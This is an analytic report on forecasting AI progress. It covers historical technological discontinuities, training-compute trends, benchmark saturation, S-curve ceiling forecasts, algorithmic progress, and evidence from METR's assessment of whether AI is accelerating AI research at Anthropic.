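For its AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, a research group studied historical technologies to judge how likely abrupt progress is in AI. It measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If a new invention reaches 800, it delivers 100 years of progress in five, which makes a discontinuity of 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation is

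$$D = \frac{\ln(Q_1/Q_0)}{k} - \Delta t$$

where Q₀ is the last record, Q₁ is the new one and Δt is the time between them. Explosives show how large D can be. Their power per kilogram, relative to TNT, rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, so k was about 0.0014. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500, which this formula converts to some 5,600 years of progress. AI Impacts calculated about 7,000 years from its fuller record.

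The formula divides by k, so the same jump equals fewer years of progress in a faster-moving field. A tenfold jump equals 115 years of progress at k = 0.02, 6.6 years at the pace of Moore's law and less than two years at k = 1.19, the original growth rate of METR's time horizon. At that last rate, a ten-year discontinuity would require an almost 150,000-fold jump. The absence of ten-year jumps in AI is therefore weak evidence that AI progress is smooth.

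AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, 39 of them equal to at least a hundred years. Many were doubtful because the earlier trend was noisy or sparse. Only ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile, produced a jump of at least a hundred years that was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. The group had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its counts as a loose upper bound on how common they are.

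| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps of 10+ years | Jumps of 100+ years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Performance of a product, such as cotton cleaned per worker | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Most of the jumps were in features that are good to have but not the product's main purpose. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its cargo holds and ran it at a loss for years. One designer's ambition was enough to produce a 400-year jump in ship size. The measures forecasters use for cost trends are closer to those in the performance row, where jumps were rare, although six trends are too few to be sure.

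The size of a jump also depends on the assumed trend. British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a hyperbola that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The trend did not continue, and no one built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

Some jumps happen when steady progress crosses a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how aeroplanes improved for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. When one could, in 1919, it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. An analyst who followed the speed and range of aircraft, instead of the Atlantic record, could have predicted the jump. AI could produce similar jumps if customers buy an agent only once it can finish a whole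 job without help.

### Chess, image recognition and Go

AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten years of progress in the AI trends it measured. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* reports that the largest jump in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018 was equal to four years of progress, in 2008. The Swedish association that compiles the ratings had just moved some programs to faster computers, and a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, also entered the list then. The new hardware probably accounts for about 120 rating points, enough to double the odds of winning a game.

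In image recognition, the neural network AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the pictures in the 2012 ImageNet contest, while no other entrant in the first three years had an error rate below 25%. Many people date the rise of deep learning to this result. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three years of progress using the error rate itself, four using its logarithm, and six using its inverse. The two earlier contests are too few to show which figure is best.

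Go, the AI case that most people remember as a jump, was not among the 38 trends. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the European champion 5–0, which many had expected to take another decade. AI Impacts also wrote in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that it had not investigated whether AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, was a discontinuity in the ability of one system to play several games.

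Progress in Go looks less abrupt over a longer period. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs took more than thirty years to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the world's best player, which they reached in 2017. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in playing strength and forecast a superhuman program in about four years, which was a year or two too early. AlphaGo also ran on far more hardware than its rivals, with 280 graphics chips in its largest version. More hardware alone raised its rating from about 2,200, an amateur's level, to over 3,000, a professional's. Much of the apparent jump in skill therefore came from its developer's willingness to use more computing power.

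### Training compute after 2010

That willingness had changed the trend in training compute several years before AlphaGo. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected the training compute of more than 120 milestone AI systems published since 1952. Compute doubled about every 18 to 21 months until 2010, depending on which of their figures is used, and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. They found that the trend became steeper without a visible jump, and their results barely change if the break is placed in 2012 instead of 2010.

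A forecaster in 2010 who expected the old rate to continue would have made one of these predictions for 2022:

| Doubling time before 2010 | k | Forecast growth, 2010–2022 | Growth with six-month doublings | Forecast too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.46 | 256-fold | 17 million-fold | 66,000 |
| 20 months | 0.42 | 147-fold | 17 million-fold | 114,000 |
| 21.3 months | 0.39 | 108-fold | 17 million-fold | 155,000 |

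Updating the forecast would have helped only if the forecaster had also discarded old data. The average k over the whole record from 1952 was still only 0.55 in 2016, a doubling every 15 months, although the rate had tripled six years earlier. An average over the previous five years would have shown the new rate by 2015. Farmer and Lafond got their best results with long windows of data, but these work only while the rate is constant.

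A jump is also easy to mistake for a change of rate. Sevilla and colleagues identify a group of very large models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, that used about a hundred times as much computation as other systems of their time. They chose the group by intuition, justified it afterwards with a statistical threshold, and are not confident in the distinction. But it explains a result from 2018, when Amodei and Hernandez drew a single line through 15 systems and found that computation doubled every 3.4 months (k = 2.4). The doubling was that fast because their line started with ordinary models and ended with very large ones.

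Extending the earlier trend from 2017 to 2020 would have predicted growth of about 1,500-fold, but GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. Concluding then that growth had stopped would also have been wrong. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (k = 1.6).

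Jumps and changes of rate often come together. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change of rate, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. When physicists discovered a new family of superconductors in the 1980s, the record temperature jumped by the equivalent of 140 years of earlier progress, and its yearly gain went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin. The brightest artificial lights improved by about half a percent a year (k = 0.005) before a jump in 1943, and by 90% a year (k = 0.64) for 65 years after it. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should doubt that the old rate of progress will continue.

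### Breaks that the error formula already includes

Farmer and Lafond have a good answer to the objection that trends break. Their hindcasts covered dozens of real technologies, including some whose trends changed, so the errors they measured already include those caused by such changes. A forecaster can therefore give a fair range for solar prices without knowing whether or when their trend will change, just as an insurer can price fire cover without knowing which house will burn.

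The defence works for the kind of data behind it, but training compute is a different kind of data. If an analyst in 2010 had applied the formula to a yearly record going back to 1952, with a k of 0.46, it would have predicted a typical error of a factor of about seven after twelve years. The actual error was a factor of at least 66,000, more than five times the typical error on a logarithmic scale. If the formula were right about training compute, an error that large should practically never happen.

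The formula describes the cost of a unit, but training compute depends on how many units developers buy. Chip performance per dollar still improves about as fast as training compute grew before 2010, so the faster growth since then came mostly from bigger budgets and longer training runs. We can't predict how much money investors will put into AI from the history of beer, transistors or solar panels.

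The errors measured on Farmer and Lafond's 53 cost records are a fair guide to ordinary breaks in trend, but a poor one to extreme breaks or lasting stagnation. AI Impacts found about one clear century-sized jump per thousand years of trend data. The 53 records, at 15 to 20 years each, add up to about a thousand years, so they might contain one such jump or none. They also leave out technologies that did not improve.

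Pooling past forecast errors across technologies also fails when many technologies depart from their trends at once. This would happen if AI began to speed up research in every field, and past errors would then be no guide to the size of the change.

### FrontierMath: from 5% to 97.6%

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems written by experts. Tier 4, its hardest part, contains problems that can take a specialist days. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of it. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a revised version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

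But a score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so equal gains in ability produce unequal gains in percentage points. Log-odds, the logarithm of the share solved divided by the share unsolved, have no such limits, and statistical models of benchmarks such as Ho and colleagues' assume that log-odds rise in proportion to ability. The log-odds rose from −2.94 to 3.71 between the two Tier 4 scores, or 0.475 a month if the rise was steady. The table shows the scores that a steady rise would have produced.

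| Month | Log-odds on a straight line | Score on that line | Reported best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | −2.94 | 5% | about 5%, original version |
| October 2025 | −1.52 | 18% | – |
| January 2026 | −0.09 | 48% | – |
| April 2026 | 1.33 | 79% | – |
| June 2026 | 2.28 | 91% | 88%, revised version |
| September 2026 | 3.71 | 98% | 97.6%, revised version |

On this line, the score gains 31 points between January and April but only seven between June and September, although ability rises by the same amount in both periods. The June score, which Digital Applied (2026) reports for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was not used to draw the line but lies within a month's progress of it. A steady rise in ability is therefore plausible, but one intermediate point is not enough to prove it.

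The reported scores also come from two versions of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that the organisation released the new version on June 12, 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It had already been correcting individual problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes one that the organisation corrected and gave again to every model that had scored above 10%. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it.

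Errors like these affect high scores most. If a fifth of the official answers were wrong, a model that solved every problem would score 80%, and progress would seem to stop there until someone corrected the test. A weak model that scored 5% would have scored only about 6% on a corrected version. Comparing the first and last scores is therefore reasonable, but scores from the months before June probably understate what the models could do.

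The repair probably surprised forecasters too. In May 2026, traders on the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* saw a 4% chance that the score would reach 90%. Their median forecast was just under 70%. They had seen results only from the old version, although the rules said that an updated version of similar difficulty would count. A model passed 90% within about four months.

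Log-odds also become unreliable near 100%, and a benchmark can no longer measure the pace of progress once a single problem decides whether the trend bends up or down. The revised tier has 43 problems, two of them public. If the score leaves out those two, 97.6% means 40 out of 41. One fewer correct answer would have lowered the log-odds from 3.7 to 3.0 and turned an apparent acceleration since June into a slowdown, while one more would have made the log-odds infinite.

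### Forecasts of a ceiling

A benchmark score has to level off, because nobody can solve more than all the problems. Some forecasters expect AI itself to level off. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, describe AI's history as a series of waves, each following a logistic curve, the standard formula for an S-curve:

$$L(t) = a_0 + \sum_i \frac{a_i}{1 + e^{-(t-m_i)/w_i}}$$

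For each wave, a is the ceiling, m is the midpoint (when growth is fastest) and w sets how long the wave takes. Jin and colleagues fitted the formula to the cumulative number of famous AI systems from 1950 to 2023, which gave midpoints of 1957, 1993 and mid-2024 for the three waves. The third wave, deep learning, has a ceiling of 1,665 systems and reaches a plateau between 2035 and 2040 unless a theoretical breakthrough starts another wave. A separate fit to the number of AI papers posted online gives a similar midpoint, late 2024. They conclude that a technological singularity, in which AI surpasses people in every respect and transforms society, will not come soon.

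The ceiling is the weakest part of the forecast. Long before the midpoint, a logistic curve is almost exactly an exponential:

$$L(t) \approx a\,e^{-m/w}\,e^{t/w}$$

The data then determine w and the product a·e^(−m/w), but not a and m separately. A curve with twice the ceiling and a midpoint 0.693w later looks the same until growth slows. The data that Jin and colleagues used end in 2023, before the midpoint they estimated. The table compares their third wave with another logistic curve, calculated for this report, that has twice the ceiling and the same values in 2013 and 2023.

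| Year | Ceiling 1,665, fastest growth in 2024 | Ceiling 3,330, fastest growth in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 110 | 110 |
| 2018 | 306 | 289 |
| 2023 | 693 | 693 |
| 2030 | 1,302 | 1,741 |
| 2040 | 1,620 | 2,977 |

Between 2013 and 2023 the curves never differ by more than 6%, but by 2040 one is nearly twice as high as the other. The published fit has a typical error of only about four systems, so the data favour the lower ceiling if growth follows a logistic curve exactly. Nobody knows whether it does. Another formula in the same comparison, which economists use for bubbles that speed up towards a critical date, fits almost equally well (an R² of 0.9995 against 0.9996), even though it implies that growth will speed up rather than level off.

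The estimates are also inconsistent with each other. Jin and colleagues fitted separate curves for systems from universities, from industry and from collaborations between them. Growth is fastest in 2017 for universities, 2021 for collaborations and 2022 for industry. The sum of the three curves must therefore slow after 2022, but the curve for the total grows fastest in 2024. The three ceilings add up to 1,192 systems, while the ceiling for the total is 1,665. Systems outside the three groups might account for some of the gap, but forecasting when a wave will end requires more stable estimates.

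Later evidence contradicts the claim that AI was developing fastest around 2024, at least if development is measured by ability. Epoch AI's capability index and METR's time horizon have both risen faster since 2024 than before. But growth in the number of AI papers has slowed, which is consistent with a peak in yearly output around then. Counts of papers and famous systems may well level off while AI systems improve faster. The plateau forecast for 2035 to 2040 remains untested.

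A series of S-curves can also support the opposite forecast. Fisher and Severini (2025) write in *Making AI Inevitable* that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a singularity in the 2040s, also believes that each technology levels off. Kurzweil assumes that a steeper curve always follows, so progress as a whole remains exponential. Jin and colleagues also expect new breakthroughs but leave them out of the forecast because nobody can predict when they will come. The fitted curves do not show which assumption is right. Fisher and Severini consider such assumptions about the path of technology one of the main sources of disagreement about AI's future.

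An S-curve forecast is more reliable when its ceiling is known independently of the data. Jin and colleagues also fitted an S-curve to the share of people who use the internet, which cannot exceed 100%. AI training has similar but softer limits. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year (k = 0.34), and that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. Frontier developers would reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If other sources of growth kept their pace, training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, though developers could compensate by using more chips.

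A second limit is the supply of chips. Epoch AI notes that within a few years the leading developers' share of the world's AI computing power may be too large to keep rising quickly. Training compute now grows fivefold a year. If it then grew only as fast as chip sales, 2.5-fold a year, it would increase 16-fold in three years instead of 125-fold. A forecaster can estimate these limits before any slowdown shows in the data and revise them as factories open or budgets change.

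## Progress that comes from software and from AI doing AI research

Limits on chips and training time can slow the growth of training compute, but they do not directly limit improvements in methods, which supply almost half of the growth in effective compute. Better methods are also the part of AI progress that AI can help produce. If AI helps enough, the improvement rate (k) will rise as AI gets better, but the patent method, Moore's law and METR's trend line all assume that k is constant.

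### How much computation a better method saves

Analysts measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation is needed to reach the same result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given loss has halved about every eight months (k = 1.04). Developers seldom retrain a model to match an old result, so the estimate comes from fitted curves that relate loss to computation, data and date. The halving time is how long better methods took to lower the loss as much as doubling the computation would have.

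The 2024 figure covers only pretraining. The later estimate by Ho and colleagues, k = 1.8, uses scores on many benchmarks, so it probably also reflects gains from reinforcement learning.

Both figures describe progress as a function of time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that it may depend more on growing computing budgets. Two changes could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the transformer, and they found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the benefit came from training larger models.

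The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Computing budgets for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year (k = 1.41). If methods improved at k = 1.04 only because budgets grew, they improve 0.74 times as fast as budgets grow. If budget growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year (k = 0.92), the recent growth rate of chip sales, methods would improve at only k = 0.68. Effective compute would then grow at k = 1.60, instead of the 1.96 expected if methods kept improving at k = 1.04.

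Results from a public contest called nanoGPT are evidence against the strongest version of this argument. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss on fixed hardware as fast as they can. According to METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), the training time fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which gives k = 0.94, close to the 2024 estimate, with no increase in scale. Some of the methods may still have come from researchers who had large computers to test them on.

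### Why software is hard for the general models

Many software advances never appear in patents, as the AI estimates showed. Cost records for physical products are also a poor guide to how fast these advances spread. A new chip takes about a year to dominate sales, while a better training method can work on every chip a developer already owns as soon as engineers install it. Rivals can copy the method from a paper or learn it from a former employee.

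Wright's law needs a count of units produced, but copying software costs almost nothing, so the number of copies is a poor measure of experience. The closest substitute is the computation spent on training. If larger training budgets cause methods to improve, each doubling of the budget cuts the computation needed for a given result by 40%. This relationship resembles Wright's law, but nobody has tested it on new data as Lafond and colleagues tested theirs.

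Software also has no fixed product, and its improvement rate varies widely with the task. METR collected two other public records in which the hardware stays the same. The chess program Stockfish gained about 675 rating points from 2013 to 2026, so its odds of winning doubled every 2.3 years (k = 0.30). Gurobi, a commercial program for problems such as scheduling, became 1.4 times as fast over four yearly releases (k = 0.08), although some programs of this type once doubled in speed every year. The rates in the three records differ by a factor of 11. All are well below the 2.288 that the patent formula gives for the fastest software domain, which is a different kind of software.

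### A small model of feedback

Economists describe the pace of research with an equation like this one:

$$k_A = c\,E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

A is the level of the software, k_A is its yearly growth rate, E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to effort, so doubling E multiplies k_A by 2^λ. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of A multiplies k_A by 2^(−β) if effort stays the same.

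If human effort grows at a steady rate g, the growth rate of software settles at λg/β. In this model, software improves at a constant rate only if effort keeps growing, which may be one reason why technologies with steadily growing research follow Moore's law.

AI changes the equation once it can replace human researchers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A and

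$$k_A \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If λ − β = 0, every software doubling takes the same amount of time. If λ − β = 0.2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, times as long as the last one, and if λ − β = −0.2, each takes 1.15 times as long. The table shows how many times better the software becomes in each case if the first doubling takes eight months.

| Time | λ − β = −0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = 0.2 |
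|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 2 years | 6.3 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 years | 13 | 23 | 79 |
| 4 years | 24 | 64 | 1,800 |

The first year's results are too close together to tell apart with any existing measure. In the last column, the doubling times shrink so fast that the software would become infinitely good after a little over five years. That can't happen, so some limit outside the equation, such as chips, energy or the minimum computation a task requires, would have to slow progress before then.

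*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses this equation in a different notation and cites earlier work that found λ > β possible, though with mixed evidence. In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. They listed several things that could end an acceleration early, including shortages of data and computing power, and AI skills that are useful for little besides research. They did not find the evidence for any of these possibilities overwhelming.

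### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether feedback has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from August to October, interviewing around fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

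METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Moving the zero point of such an index does not change the ratio between two slopes, but the ratio is meaningful only if the index's units are the same size throughout, and Lewis disputes that they are.

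The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by a return to the old rate of progress. Adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change in the rate the better explanation.

Other choices of method give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

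Readers can examine the case that Anthropic sped up, but they have to trust METR's judgement about why. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, because publishing it could help rival developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

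METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. Anthropic offered one team member a job during the project. The team member declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

METR also found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. The equation in which AI does all the research therefore does not describe Anthropic today, because people still do part of the work and AI speeds them up.

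### From a doubled pace to a forecast for 2027

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling what researchers get done. Cotra did not work on METR's assessment.

1. Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so better methods had to supply all of the extra growth. With k = 1.3 for compute and 1.1 for methods, doubling the total of 2.4 means that methods must improve at 3.5, about three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
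2. Researchers need computers for experiments as well as their own time. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping the new pace going for several months therefore takes an even larger gain, perhaps tenfold.

The result depends heavily on the second step. With the labour exponent of 0.8 that Douglas and Verstyuk used, labour would need to become only four times as productive to produce a threefold gain in methods. With an exponent of 0.41, based on Anthropic's spending, it would need to become 15 times as productive.

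Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculation. Such reports are weak evidence, though. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic survey, and noted that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. In July, Thomas Kwa argued in one of METR's *Notes* that the eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's contributors merge each day implied an uplift above two.

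The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR's assessment came out. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This fits METR's figures, since 80% of an extra 0.9 is 0.72, which gives a speed-up of about 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% in their model, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most optimistic about speed.

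The forecasters now focus on when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, meaning an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. All the forecasters now think one will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

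| Method | Includes further speed-up from AI? | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research skill | No | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of task automation | No | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | No | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | Yes | February 2027 |

The table shows that the forecast relies less on feedback than it might seem. Three of the four methods extend recent trends without adding further acceleration and still give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The simulations give an earlier date partly because they usually start with more skilled AI researchers. The date moves later if the simulations must also match a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

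Much therefore depends on whether the past year's pace will last. Kwa's simpler model, which METR published in February, had forecast 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, because past observations are noisy and small changes in acceleration can move the date a lot.

### Experiments need chips

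AI can generate unlimited ideas, but testing them takes computers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input can replace another. At σ = 0, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. At σ = 1, the inputs combine as in the production function of Douglas and Verstyuk, and at higher values researchers can largely make up for missing chips. The table shows how much research effort grows when labour grows but computing power does not, if both inputs have equal weight.

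| σ | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, feedback can produce runaway growth only if ideas become easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

One study estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing, from the wages, headcounts and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Comparing labour with total research computing gave σ = 2.58. But experiments also have to grow as models grow, so a second version counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could run. It gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two versions support opposite conclusions about whether more research labour can make up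 for limited computing. Both rely on only 27 yearly observations and assume that research computing is a third of training compute for every company in every year.

METR's finding provides a rough test. If methods now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast because of labour alone, σ = 0.5 with equal weights cannot be right, because extra labour alone could then never more than double research effort. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a similar conclusion about strong bottlenecks, but thinks weaker ones could still appear later. He has moved strongly towards expecting earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion afterwards. Even without compounding, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

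The test fails if Anthropic also bought far more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company has a strong incentive to buy more when its researchers become more productive. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't rule this out, because experiments use a separate part of the budget. In Tadepalli's model, software progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and research computing to the power 0.45. If both inputs grew in the same proportion, labour would account for 55% of the effect, which would reduce METR's 80% to 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

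If he is right, the faster pace depends partly on the supply of chips, which also limits the growth of training runs.

### Designing experiments and choosing problems

A model that designs better experiments needs fewer chips to make the same discovery. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight open-ended tasks typical of AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so differences in coding skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of H100 chip time. The paper compared 20 models with the best result on each task from a group of 24 human experts.

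Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the experts with 2.3 times less computation (95% interval 1.15 to 4.4) and at about a thirtieth of the cost. In Tadepalli's equation, a 2.3-fold gain in the value of research computing speeds up software progress by a factor of 1.45, so compute would still limit progress, but less than before.

On this measure, the leading models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025 (k = 2.8), after doubling every 14 months before that (k = 0.6). But the models' final scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no change of trend, so the acceleration depends partly on which measure is used. The efficiency measure is more relevant to feedback, because it estimates how much more a laboratory can do with the same chips.

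TasteVal gives the model a problem to solve, but researchers also have to decide which problems are worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests part of that skill by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Experienced researchers agree with one another on an estimated 77% of the 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them on 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. If AI cannot choose good research problems, human attention could become the bottleneck even where chips are plentiful.

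### Evidence from one company

METR examined only Anthropic, and the 1.4-fold figure for all developers is compatible with much weaker acceleration at the others. A speed-up could also have causes other than AI doing AI research. Reasoning models were behind the acceleration that Epoch AI found, and they were a new kind of product, which could raise the pace even if AI did none of the research.

Public records show little sign that AI is speeding up progress in algorithmic efficiency, the field where such feedback matters most. By August 2026, METR's review of discoveries found a sharp rise in reports of security flaws. The encryption software OpenSSL, for example, had six in 2025 and 39 in the first seven months of 2026. The rate at which mathematical problems were solved had probably risen too. But none of seven records of algorithmic efficiency, including nanoGPT, Stockfish and Gurobi,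 showed a clear acceleration. AI had made five contributions to nanoGPT, which together accounted for a small share of its progress.

METR finds this puzzling, because AI companies often announce that their models have made their own software more efficient. Companies may be keeping their best methods secret, and they spend far more on AI research than the volunteers who enter public contests. The public data end in August, so they miss the strongest recent models. They are still the main evidence that outsiders can check, and so far they support a constant rate.

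### What a constant-rate forecast would get wrong

The next table compares three possible futures with a forecast that uses Anthropic's pace from before October 2025. It measures progress from November 2026 in years of progress at that old pace.

| Scenario | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast at the old pace | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Speed-up fades away over a year | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
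| Pace stays doubled | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Pace doubles again every year | 1.2 | 2.9 | 8.7 |

If compute bottlenecks end the speed-up, the old forecast falls half a year behind and stays there, which is the same error that a jump in level causes. A forecaster who had switched to the doubled pace would then overestimate progress by a growing margin. If the pace stays doubled, a constant rate still works, provided that the forecaster estimates it only from data since October 2025. The last scenario is the only one in which every constant rate fails, because each new estimate is out of date by the time the forecaster uses it.

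The general error formula would not reveal a doubled pace of progress in time, because after one year the change would look like ordinary forecast error. At k = 2.4, the line fitted to the 53 technologies gives a typical error of about 2.0 in logarithms for a one-year forecast based on five years of data. A doubled pace would exceed the forecast by 2.4, only 1.2 times the typical error.

Six months of data could not separate the three scenarios, since they differ by only 0.3 years of progress. METR's estimate, based on about a year of data, had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After another year, the average pace would be 1.5 if the speed-up faded, 2.0 if it held and 2.9 if it compounded, so the scenarios could start to become distinguishable in late 2027. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) used a stricter test, in which forecasters judged whether effective compute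 would grow three times as fast over a two-year period. If such an acceleration started now, confirming it could take until late 2028. If Lifland and colleagues are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, it could arrive before the data show whether progress is compounding.
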